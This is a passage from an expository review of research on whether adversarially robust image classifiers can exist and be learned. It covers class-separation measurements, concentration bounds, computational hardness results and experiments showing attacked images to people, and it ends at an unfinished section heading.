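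A classifier can obey the theorem and still be robust on every photograph. Suppose someone has a list of labelled photographs in which any two with different labels are more than 20 apart in the ℓ2 norm. The classifier gives an image the label of a listed photograph if the two are within 10 of each other, and otherwise returns "no label". Every listed photograph then keeps its label under any change of up to 10, which is more than the theorem's 6.3. Yet almost every other image in these classes is fragile, because it lies near the surface of a ball of radius 10 centred on a listed photograph. In 150,528 dimensions, the fraction of such a ball's volume that is more than 6.3 from the surface has about 65,000 zeros after the decimal point. The listed photographs are exceptions because they are at the centres of the balls.

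So the theorem does not contradict the claim that people, or some machine, classify natural images robustly. Dai and Gifford call their result unconditional, but that holds only because it concerns a different collection of images. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, describes theorems in this field as consequences of assumptions about the classifier, the data and how changes are measured. Giving every possible image equal weight is an assumption about the data. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) discusses a related theorem that assumes such an even spread, and calls the assumption "surely not true for natural images".

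The same-answer rule widens the distance further, because it counts it as a failure when an attacker erases a faint drawing and the viewer correctly stops seeing it. If an image is barely recognisable, any budget, however small, may be enough to change what it shows.

The theorem rules out any person or machine whose answers survive such changes on most of the images they can recognise, including very noisy ones. The argument from human vision depends only on photographs of different classes being far enough apart, as in the list above. Only measurements of actual photographs can show whether they are.

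## Whether natural image classes leave room for a robust classifier

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. For each image in a collection, they searched for the closest image with a different label. The smallest of these distances is the collection's class separation. If it is more than twice the budget ε, an attacker cannot turn two images of different classes into the same picture, because at least one would have to change by more than ε.

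They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The last column below gives half the class separation, which is the smallest budget at which two classes could meet.

| Collection | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Class separation of the training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Half the class separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
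| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The usual budgets are all well below the limit. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, got the same figure for CIFAR-10 with the training and test images together. That figure allows changes of up to 27 brightness steps per value, and attackers usually get eight. On MNIST, the answer depends on which budget is used. Tramèr's team used 0.4, which is over the limit, and one of them turned digits into other digits by hand within that budget.

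Yang's group excluded a few images. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and another is mostly noise. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two others are noisy. Such duplicates make the class separation zero, and no classifier can match both labels. But the excluded images are a handful among 73,257 training images in SVHN and 257,748 in Restricted ImageNet.

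### A classifier made of distances

Separated classes always allow a robust classifier, and Yang and colleagues prove this by constructing one. Let dᵢ(x) be the distance from a picture x to the nearest image of class i. The classifier answers with the class whose distance is smallest:

g(x) = the class i with the smallest dᵢ(x)

Suppose the class separation is 2r and x is one of the cat images. Its distance to the cat class is 0, and its distance to every other class is at least 2r. If an attacker moves x by ε, each distance changes by at most ε, so x is now at most ε from the cat class and at least 2r − ε from any other. As long as ε is less than r, the cat class is still closest and g still outputs "cat". The robust accuracy of g on these images is therefore 100% at any budget below r.

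A network can also fit such a function. Yang's group trained networks of standard design on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, including the test images. Under their gradient-based attack, robust accuracy on the test images was at least 99.9% for all three datasets. They acknowledge that training on the test images makes the test unfair, but they only wanted to know whether a network could represent a robust and accurate function on these images.

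### What separation leaves open

None of this shows that the classifier would be accurate on a new photograph. In the proof, g measures the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and nobody has a complete list of those images. With a finite list, a new photograph of a cat is some distance from every listed cat and may be closer to a listed dog.

Separation by itself proves little, as an experiment in the same paper shows. When Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels, the class separation of CIFAR-10 fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice what a budget of 0.031 requires. So a classifier can also assign meaningless labels to the CIFAR-10 photographs with perfect robustness, though it would do no better than guessing on new photographs. Yang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that images of the same class are closer together, but the averages suggest that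 the effect is slight. The nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 away on average with the real labels and 0.476 away with random ones. In the ℓ∞ norm, two photographs are at least 0.212 apart if any one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness steps, and almost any two photographs differ by that much somewhere.

In thousands of dimensions, samples of any realistic size can look well separated whether or not the classes are. For a more extreme example, suppose two classes are both spread evenly over the cube of all possible images. They overlap completely, so no classifier can do better than chance. Yet in a random sample of 60,000 such images at CIFAR-10's size, the closest two would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart.

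Yang's group concede that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution the images come from. They argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since they found none between the test and training images. This is a fair inference about pairs drawn at random, but an attacker chooses pictures deliberately and needs only one suitable picture near the photograph. In the group's own training runs, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 was much less robust on new images, with a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images.

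### How much failure the theorems can force

The 2018 theorems about spheres and similar spaces start from a classifier's errors and show that nearly every point is close to one. Mahloujifar, who had extended the result beyond spheres, worked with three colleagues to find out how far it holds for real images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, they look for the set of errors that does the least damage. For an error rate α and a budget ε, let

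h(α, ε) = the smallest possible μ(E_ε), among all sets E with μ(E) ≥ α

Here μ is the share of images that a set contains, and E_ε is the set E together with everything within ε of it. Under the true-label rule, a classifier that errs on a share α of images has a robust error of at least h(α, ε), and exactly h(α, ε) if its errors form the best set E.

Computing h would require knowing the distribution of images and checking every possible set. Mahloujifar's team instead use a sample and search only among simple sets. For ℓ∞ changes, the error set E is everything outside T boxes, and for ℓ2 changes it is a union of T balls. They prove that the result converges to the true h as T grows, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images. To place the boxes, they find the images with the closest neighbours, sort these into T clusters and enclose each cluster in a box. Keeping errors out of these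 dense clusters works because an error inside one would put the whole cluster within the attacker's reach.

They compared the result with leading robustly trained networks, allowing about the same number of ordinary errors.

| Collection and budget | Network: ordinary error | Network: robust error | Best error set found: share of images | Share of images within the budget of that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
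| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

Apart from sampling error, the true minimum can be no higher than the value for the best set found. On CIFAR-10, concentration of measure therefore accounts for a robust error of at most about 29%, so it cannot explain the gap between that figure and the network's 53%. On MNIST, the network's robust error was close to the estimate for ℓ∞ changes but far from it for ℓ2 changes. Mahloujifar's team leave open whether researchers can build more robust classifiers or whether some other obstacle prevents this.

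However, the comparison classifier is imaginary, defined to be right inside the boxes and wrong outside them. The researchers warn that finding a real classifier like this may be infeasible. Because of the true-label rule, their estimate also does not depend on how close the classes are to each other.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the calculation ignores labels. In their example, each of two classes is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the least damaging set of errors is the end of one cloud farthest from the other. A classifier with those errors would be wrong only about the clearest cases, and no ordinary training method would produce it.

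Zhang was also one of Mahloujifar's co-authors, and the new paper repairs the estimate with CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The uncertainty of an image is

1 − p + q

where p is the share of people who chose the official label and q is the share who chose the most popular alternative. It is 0 if everybody agrees with the official label and 0.6 if 70% say "cat", the official label, and 30% say "dog". The average over all test images is below 0.1, but over the images that robustly trained networks get wrong it is between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only sets of errors with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers that err on at least 8% of images, this lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90% to about 82%. The best network of the time reached 66%.

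That leaves 16 percentage points unexplained. The ceiling may be higher than 82%, because the search can miss better sets. It also does not apply to a classifier that makes fewer mistakes, so it would not limit a person who sees more in these pictures than the networks do.

### Pairs of images that can meet

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found an exact limit that does account for the labels. It uses the original-label rule and does not assume any errors to begin with.

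Take a cat and a dog that are at most 2ε apart. An attacker can turn both into the picture halfway between them. A classifier gives that picture one answer, so it fails on the cat or on the dog. Now form as many such pairs as possible, using each image only once. If 100 cats and 100 dogs yield ten pairs, every classifier fails on at least ten of the 200 images, or 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier does exactly this well. For two equally common classes,

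smallest possible robust error = (1 − C) / 2

where C is the share of cats left without a partner in the best pairing, here 0.9. For continuous distributions, finding C is a problem of optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Moving a cat onto a dog costs nothing if they are within 2ε of each other and costs 1 if they are not.

When the class separation is more than 2ε, there are no pairs, C is 1 and the smallest possible error is zero. Yang and colleagues report that such estimates are zero on standard datasets for the usual budgets. Bhagoji's group compared the smallest possible error with the error of robustly trained networks and found that the gap grows with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. These networks therefore fail on images for which a robust answer exists. But the calculation treats the dataset as if it contained every image,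 so it has the same weakness as the class separations above.

### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal and colleagues show that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must put nearly all its probability on a tiny part of image space. They call such a class concentrated, which is confusing because concentration of measure is a property of evenly spread data and causes the robustness problem that a concentrated class can avoid.

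In their theorem, images are points in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an ℓ2 budget ε. Then for at least one class, say "cat", it robustly classifies at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images correctly. Let A be the region that the classifier labels "cat", and let the core be the part of A that is at least ε from its edge. A cat outside the core is either misclassified or can be moved out of A by a perturbation smaller than ε, so at least a fraction 1 − δ of the cats must lie in the core.

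The core has very little volume. If one places a ball of radius ε around each of its points, the result still fits inside A. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality, a classical result in geometry, gives a lower limit on how much a shape grows when one thickens it like this:

Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/n) + ε · Vol(unit ball)^(1/n)

Since A itself fits inside the unit ball, the last term is at least ε · Vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives

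Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) · Vol(A)

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the core takes up less than one part in 10¹³³ of A. By the same reasoning, when K classes are equally common, at least 1 − Kδ of every class lies in such a core. With ten classes and a robust error δ of 5%, that is at least half of each class, but with a robust error of 10% or more the bound is trivial.

This is a weaker demand on the data than the enormous number makes it seem. Pal's group assume that no permitted change takes an image out of the unit ball, so at ε = 0.1 every image must lie within 0.9 of the centre. That smaller ball has only about one part in 10¹⁴⁰ of the unit ball's volume, so data spread evenly through it would count as concentrated. Under the theorem, the volume is small compared with the region A as well as with the whole ball. If A is a tenth of the ball, this changes the ratio only tenfold,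 which is negligible next to 10¹³³.

Small volume does not guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. It answers k for every image within ε of Sₖ, except those also within ε of another class's set. If an image is in Sₖ and more than 2ε from the other sets, a change of at most ε leaves it within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others, so the classifier still answers k.

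This is the argument of Yang's group with some exceptions allowed, and it doesn't depend on volume. Pal's group suspect that a different construction could work with a distance of ε instead of 2ε. The pairing argument rules that out in general, because if two classes each consist of a single image and the two images are 1.5ε apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint.

### The sphere example

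One can work out how robust a classifier is in the cap example that Pal and colleagues use against Shafahi's bound. Class 1 is the one within 0.1 of a point P, and class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of class 1 at distance θ from P is proportional to

1 / (sin θ)ⁿ⁻²

The size of the ring of points at distance θ is proportional to (sin θ)ⁿ⁻², so the two factors cancel. A random member of class 1 is therefore equally likely to be at any distance between 0 and 0.1. Without this choice of density, nearly all of class 1 would lie at the rim of the cap, where rings are by far the largest.

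Their classifier cuts the sphere at the rim of the cap. An attacker with a budget ε below 0.1 can push out the members of class 1 that are within ε of the rim, a fraction ε/0.1 of the class. In high dimensions, almost no members of class 2 are near the cap, and the classes are equally common, so the robust error is about half of ε/0.1, or 5ε. That is 5% at a budget of 0.01 and 25% at 0.05. At 0.1, the attacker can push out all of class 1.

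The case is far stronger if the cut moves from 0.1 to 0.8. In 3,072 dimensions, with P as the pole, nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, at a distance of about 1.57 from P, so the new cut misclassifies almost no points. No change smaller than 0.7 then takes a member of class 1 across the cut, and such a change can take fewer than one in 20,000 members of class 2 across it. This classifier is robust because the geometry that makes classifiers of evenly spread classes vulnerable here keeps the evenly spread class away from the compact one.

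The 2018 theorems don't rule out robust classifiers in general, because they apply to classes that are spread out enough, not to a class that is compact and far from the others. Whether photographs form such compact, separated classes is another question. Pal's group infer that photographs are concentrated partly from the fact that humans see robustly, so this concentration can't be independent proof that a robust classifier exists. To support separation, they add that a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to make it a picture of a cat, but they judge this by the true label or a person's decision.

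They also ran a check that does not rely on human robustness. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the distance to their nearest neighbour, kept the most isolated ones, and calculated the budget at which a robust classifier of those images must exist. They note that the result holds only for the sample, and that the real distribution "might be arbitrarily complex".

### If the classes overlap

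The opposing view is that classes of natural images overlap, so even the best possible classifier must make errors, and more of them under attack. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses optimal transport and the geometry of each class to derive lower bounds on the Bayes error when an attacker may change the images.

Class overlap too slight to notice in ordinary use can put a low limit on robust accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two bell-shaped classes exactly. If the centres are six standard deviations apart, the best classifier errs on 0.13% of unchanged inputs. The lowest possible error rises to 2.3% if an attacker can move each input by one standard deviation in ℓ2 distance, and to 16% if the attacker can move it by two.

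Yang and colleagues examine an earlier example by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues in which accuracy and robustness conflict. One feature matches the label except for occasional mistakes. Many other features each give a weak hint, with bell-shaped noise around an average of r for one class and −r for the other. A classifier can combine the hints to become more accurate than the first feature alone allows. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2r can shift every hint's average to that of the wrong class, so the classifier has to ignore the hints or be fooled by them. Yang and colleagues reply that the example requires a budget at least as large as the gap between the class averages, and that its noise makes the classes overlap. Neither is true of real image datasets at the usual budgets.

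The reply depends on separation measurements that completely overlapping classes could also pass. The case for overlap has a similar weakness. Apart from a few duplicates, no photograph appears twice with different labels, so researchers cannot count overlaps directly. They have to fit a model that fills in the space between the photographs, and the result depends largely on which model they choose. Bell curves overlap everywhere because their tails never end, whereas the distance classifier treats the same images as isolated points, which makes the Bayes error zero.

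Human labels give some independent information about unchanged images. In CIFAR-10H, the average uncertainty is less than 0.1, which implies that, on average, fewer than 10% of people reject the official label. If the correct answer is whatever a randomly chosen person would say, a classifier that always gives the official label is wrong less than 10% of the time, so the Bayes error is also below 10%.

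Zhang and Evans also tested how much the disputed images matter to a robustly trained network. They had it abstain on the 2% of images with an uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy on the rest was 60.4%, compared with 59.5% on the full set, so disputed images account for very few of its errors. Many clear images could still lie within 8/255 of an image that people would dispute or relabel. CIFAR-10H cannot show whether they do, because its labellers saw only unchanged images.

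## Why a robust classifier may exist and still be out of reach

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists, it may be impossible to build. A rule that gives every image the right answer could take longer than the age of the universe to compute. A classifier that runs quickly may still be impossible to learn from a realistic number of examples, or may take too long to find even with enough examples.

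If people see robustly, then a robust classifier exists, and it runs fast enough to name the animal in a photograph within about a second. But evolution and childhood together produced that classifier, and training on a collection of labelled photographs may not be able to do the same.

### Four explanations of vulnerability

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

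1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. Limited data are enough in principle, but the computation takes too long.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They count people, who seem to classify robustly with few errors, as evidence against the first.

Their evidence against the second explanation is a theorem about elimination. Suppose a learner has a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of them perfectly robust. It tests every candidate on the training images under every permitted change and discards any that fail even once. A candidate that fails on 5% of all images survives 1,000 random training images with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. Even if the list contains 10²⁰ such candidates, the chance that any of them survives is about one in 200. The number of images needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates,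 so 10,000 images are enough for a list of 10²²⁰.

For image classes that come from neural-network generators, Bubeck and colleagues show that this logarithm is at most roughly the product of the number of weights, the number of layers and a slowly growing factor. With a million weights and ten layers, the guarantee applies from around ten million images. That is a lot of images, but far fewer than a number that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The bigger problem is time, because no computer can test 10²²⁰ candidates one by one.

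### A task with hidden directions

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task to show that computation alone can be the obstacle. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the classes differ only along a few hidden directions. Both classes follow the same bell curve along every direction perpendicular to these. Along a hidden direction, each class's values form separate bunches, like the teeth of a comb, and the teeth of one class fall between those of the other. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify an input by checking which comb its values fit. A small change to the input cannot move enough values from one comb to the other to change the answer.

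The combs are hard to find because they have the same average and spread as the bell curve and match it on a long series of further statistics. Both classes follow almost exactly the same bell curve along the wrong directions, and a learner has exponentially many sets of directions to try.

The researchers then add one more number to each input, 0 for one class and a tiny value ρ for the other. Standard methods quickly learn to use this number, which gives perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs. But an attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can alter it, and then only the hidden directions help distinguish the classes. Elimination can find a robust classifier using a number of examples proportional to d, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find one.

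A statistical-query algorithm learns only from averages over examples, such as the mean brightness of the top-left pixel in pictures of cats. Each query returns one average to within some margin τ. With real data, answering T queries takes roughly T/τ² examples, so a margin of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples per query. Ordinary network training fits this description because each step follows a gradient averaged over many images. On the constructed task, robust learning takes exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

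Some algorithms do not rely on averages. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Bubeck and colleagues expect it to fail here too, because distances to the two classes follow nearly the same distribution, but they have not proved this. They also have not proved that the classes in natural images are hidden in this way, and they call that the most important open question for their thesis.

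### Robust classifiers that are too slow to run

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) consider five possible "worlds" in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. One, missing from the list above, is a world where robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently. A program is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

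Their example of this world uses a function g that turns a string of bits into a single bit. No efficient program can compute g noticeably better than guessing. To make an input, they draw a random string x and append g(x) for one class or the opposite bit for the other. They then apply an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the message after an attacker changes a fraction of the bits. Finally, they put the class label in front as one bit.

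An ordinary classifier reads the first bit and is always right. Once an attacker erases that bit, a classifier can tell the classes apart only by computing g(x). A program with unlimited time can undo the attacker's changes and compute g(x), but an efficient program can only guess.

Replacing g with a function that has a secret key moves the obstacle from running the classifier to learning it. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but its outputs look random to everyone else. An efficient robust classifier that tolerates changes to one bit in eight then exists, but if standard cryptography is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples.

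Robust learning can also require more examples than ordinary learning without requiring exponentially more. In a task by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, the classes are two bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. One example is enough for ordinary learning, but robust learning needs a number that grows roughly with √d. For an image of CIFAR-10's size, √d is about 55.

| World | A task that fits it | For photographs, if people are robust |
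|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Images from a smooth generator with many random inputs | Ruled out |
| Robust classifiers exist, but none runs efficiently | A hard function inside an error-correcting code | Ruled out |
| An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes many more examples | Two bell-shaped clouds | Possible |
| A moderate number of examples is enough, but no efficient algorithm learns from them | A secret key, or hidden directions | Possible |
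| An efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier | Two concentric spheres, for a learner that measures length | Possible |

Degwekar and colleagues remark that people seem to be "even efficient robust classifiers" on natural tasks. If so, the brain rules out the first two worlds for photographs, at the norms and budgets where people are robust. Strictly speaking, efficiency concerns how running time grows with the size of the input, and a brain has a fixed size. The human case would instead show that a machine with the size and speed of a brain is enough, and today's image networks may still be too small.

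In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) treat people as the robust ground truth for images. They conclude that nobody can rule out a robust image classifier without limiting how complex the learned model may be.

Degwekar and colleagues doubt that photographs resemble the secret-key task. They prove that whenever an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptography depends on one-way functions, and the researchers would be very surprised if classifying pictures produced one. They therefore suggest that natural tasks have an efficient learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

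This is an argument from plausibility. Cryptographers already assume that one-way functions exist, so finding one in photographs would not contradict anything. The proof also uses a strict definition of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker makes every efficiently learned classifier do no better than guessing. Learning a robust classifier from photographs could fail to meet that definition and still be far too hard in practice.

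### A shortcut and a lookup table

Prach and Lampert constructed a task in which the obstacle is the amount of data required. Each input has d − 1 large values, each +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny value. An arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to every combination of large values, and the tiny value is +δ for one label and −δ for the other. An ordinary classifier uses the sign of the tiny value and is always right. An attacker can set that value to 0, so a robust classifier has to apply φ to the large values. It then withstands any change smaller than 1, because no such change reverses the sign of a large value.

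Since φ need not follow any pattern, a learner can only memorise it. For a training set of n examples, Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, d is 23 and the 22 large values have 4,194,304 combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these. Every learner has to guess on the rest, however long it computes, so its average robust accuracy over all possible rules is at most 50.6%.

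Human vision is evidence against such an extreme case for photographs. Most rules φ have no description much shorter than the full table of answers, which doubles in length with every added value. With 3,072 values, no machine could store it. If a brain classifies photographs robustly, its rule must be small enough to fit in a brain. A rule that takes B bits to describe is one of about 2ᴮ candidates, so by the elimination argument the number of examples required grows in proportion to B. This rules out exponential growth with the number of pixels, but if describing the visual part of a brain takes trillions of bits, the guarantee still requires trillions of examples.

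Two independent papers from 2026 help explain where the demand for data comes from: Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Both study sets of classifiers with a given VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that members of the set can label in every possible way. If the set contains a perfectly robust classifier, robust learning takes a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, whatever changes the attacker may make. Ordinary learning has the same worst-case requirement.

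This does not contradict Prach and Lampert. The set of all rules φ on 22 values has a VC dimension of 4,194,304, so learning φ takes millions of examples with or without an attacker. Ordinary learning is easy in their task only because the tiny value is a shortcut, which the attacker can remove.

Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data and combine their votes, because a single robustly trained classifier can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. Montasser also proves that some sets with a VC dimension of 10 require at least 2,047 training runs, no matter how many examples are used, and that this minimum roughly doubles with each additional dimension.

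Some of the difficulty comes from requiring a classifier to resist every change within the budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes cases in which resisting nearly all changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while resisting every change can take arbitrarily many if training has to pick one classifier from a fixed set. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) suggests that being correct on every input near a given one may be too strict a requirement. Everyday experience with altered photographs suggests only that people resist nearly all small changes. A network that did the same might be much easier to train than one that satisfied the second premise of the argument from human vision.

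### CIFAR-10 with fewer images and fewer directions

Prach and Lampert then looked for similar effects in real photographs. They used networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, measured in the ℓ2 norm. This property gives a certified lower bound on robust accuracy, which they calculated for perturbations of up to 36/255. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller subsets to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the number of images raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points, while training longer on the same images helped much less.

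Trained on all 50,000 images, one of these networks had a certified robust accuracy of 93% on those images and 62% on new ones. Lack of capacity does not explain the gap, because such networks can fit the training images almost perfectly even at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The restricted design does not explain it either, because a single design reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one training objective and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another.

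At five points per doubling, reaching 95% would take about five million images, but the gains are likely to shrink before then. The best network of this kind that Prach and Lampert cite used a million additional computer-generated images and reached 78.1%, whereas that rate would give about 84%. Its makers also filtered those images with a model trained on 940 million others, so the result relied on much more data than the million images.

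To look for shortcuts like the tiny value in their theorem, they sorted the directions in which CIFAR-10 photographs vary (the dataset's principal components) from strongest to weakest. They then trained networks on images that kept only some of these directions.

| Components kept | Share of total variation | Ordinary accuracy, new images | Certified robust accuracy, training images | Certified robust accuracy, new images |
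|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The weakest 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network using them alone classifies 85% of new images correctly. A robust network gets almost no useful information from them, because a small change can overwrite them. So CIFAR-10 does contain shortcuts that an attacker can remove.

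The other half of the comparison is weaker. Prach and Lampert cite images with only components 1–16 and 513–3,072, on which ordinary learning succeeds and robust learning mostly fails, as in their theorem. But they got this result by removing components 17–512. When those are restored and the weakest are removed instead, certified robust accuracy on new images is 61%, almost the same as with all components. Real photographs therefore contain strong patterns that carry over to new images, unlike the arbitrary rule φ.

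Prach and Lampert also prove that if a classifier robust to ℓ∞ changes exists, an exponential number of training examples is always enough to learn one. With that many examples, nearly every new image has a close neighbour in the training set, so a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust. They estimate that CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³¹ images to provide neighbours within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

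That figure depends heavily on the number of dimensions, or independent ways the photographs can vary, which they estimate at about 28. With 28 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2²⁸ (about 268 million) times as many images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates 10 to 20 dimensions for a single CIFAR-10 class, which reduces the factor to between about a thousand and a million. By one of the same measures, the images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. Such a network has not learned how few dimensions each class occupies, and a learner that had might need far fewer images than a nearest-neighbour classifier.

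### How people come to see robustly

A child inherits a visual system shaped by evolution, watches objects turn and pass into shadow, and handles them. Each of these could supply something that a dataset of 50,000 labelled thumbnails lacks. A moving object produces a long series of slightly different images of the same thing. Touch gives information about shape that does not depend on pixels, so it can't reinforce a faint pattern that happens to match the labels in photographs.

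A child also chooses what to see next by picking an object up or walking around it, whereas the theorems above concern learners that receive random examples. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* leaves for future work the case where learners can choose which inputs to ask about.

We can infer little from human robustness about what a model can learn from a dataset. In the secret-key task, a learner that starts with the key is robust without any training, while an efficient learner without it never becomes robust. Evolution may have given people something comparable to the key. It would have had to find it by trial and error, so human robustness is weak evidence that the search is feasible. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and drew on much more than labelled photographs.

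Some of the difference may come from how the images are presented. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ordinary labelled photographs, starting with blurred, low-contrast, weakly coloured versions and sharpening them during training to follow measurements of human vision from birth to age 25.

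Given pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard network classified by shape 34% of the time. Networks trained on the new schedule did so 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the settings, and adults about 96%. These networks also resisted adversarial attacks better than standard ones. The preference for shape weakened when Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages. These results give some support to the idea that better algorithms could get more robustness from existing photographs. The experiment did not test the effect of motion, touch or evolution, because the schedule imitates only sharpness, contrast and colour.

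The objection that people learn differently from machines does not affect the argument from human vision, which concludes only that a robust classifier exists. Whether an adult's visual system gives the same answer after a small change to a photograph does not depend on how that system came about.

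## Attacks designed on networks and shown to people

Until 2018, the main evidence that people's answers survive every change within the budget was everyday experience with a few doctored photographs. Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested this thoroughly, and had people classify images designed to fool networks.

### Cat or dog in 63 milliseconds

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so the group had to use a transfer attack. They designed each image on ten ImageNet networks at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another viewer. Starting from a photograph of a cat, for example, the attack averaged the ten networks' probabilities for "dog" and changed the pixels step by step to raise that average. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The group kept an altered cat or dog image only if it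 fooled all ten networks.

The researchers also put a layer that imitates the eye in front of each network. People see sharply only near the centre of gaze, so a fine pattern near the edge of a picture would have no effect on them. The layer blurs each part of the image according to its distance from the centre, using measurements of macaque vision and the distance between the viewer and the screen. An attack computed through this layer has to rely on details that a person could see. Even with the blur, the attack produced patterns that fooled all ten networks.

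The group merged some of ImageNet's classes into six familiar ones and paired them: cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. They removed pictures whose class could be guessed from their colours, such as those with large green lawns, which almost always showed dogs.

Thirty-eight people took part. Each sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at a cross in the middle. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of black-and-white static, and the person pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". There were four kinds of picture:

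- an unaltered photograph;
- an attacked photograph, such as a cat altered to make the networks answer "dog";
- a photograph with its attack pattern turned upside down;
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a pattern aimed at "cat" or "dog" and a slightly larger budget of 40 steps.

An upside-down pattern is as strong as the original and has the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the photograph and almost never fools a network. If people make more mistakes with the original pattern than with the upside-down one, the amount of noise cannot explain the difference.

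People did make more mistakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in errors.

The original pattern might still hide an ear or a snout better than the upside-down one does. The aeroplane pictures partly answer this objection, because they contain no cat or dog. Both buttons were wrong for these pictures, but people chose the pattern's target class more than half the time. This held for all three pairs of classes, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, where people also answered fastest. So the patterns contain something that people associate with the target class. Elsayed's group noticed that many of them break up or sharpen the edges of objects, change textures,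 or use dark areas, where a small change in brightness is easier to see.

### What the time limit allows one to conclude

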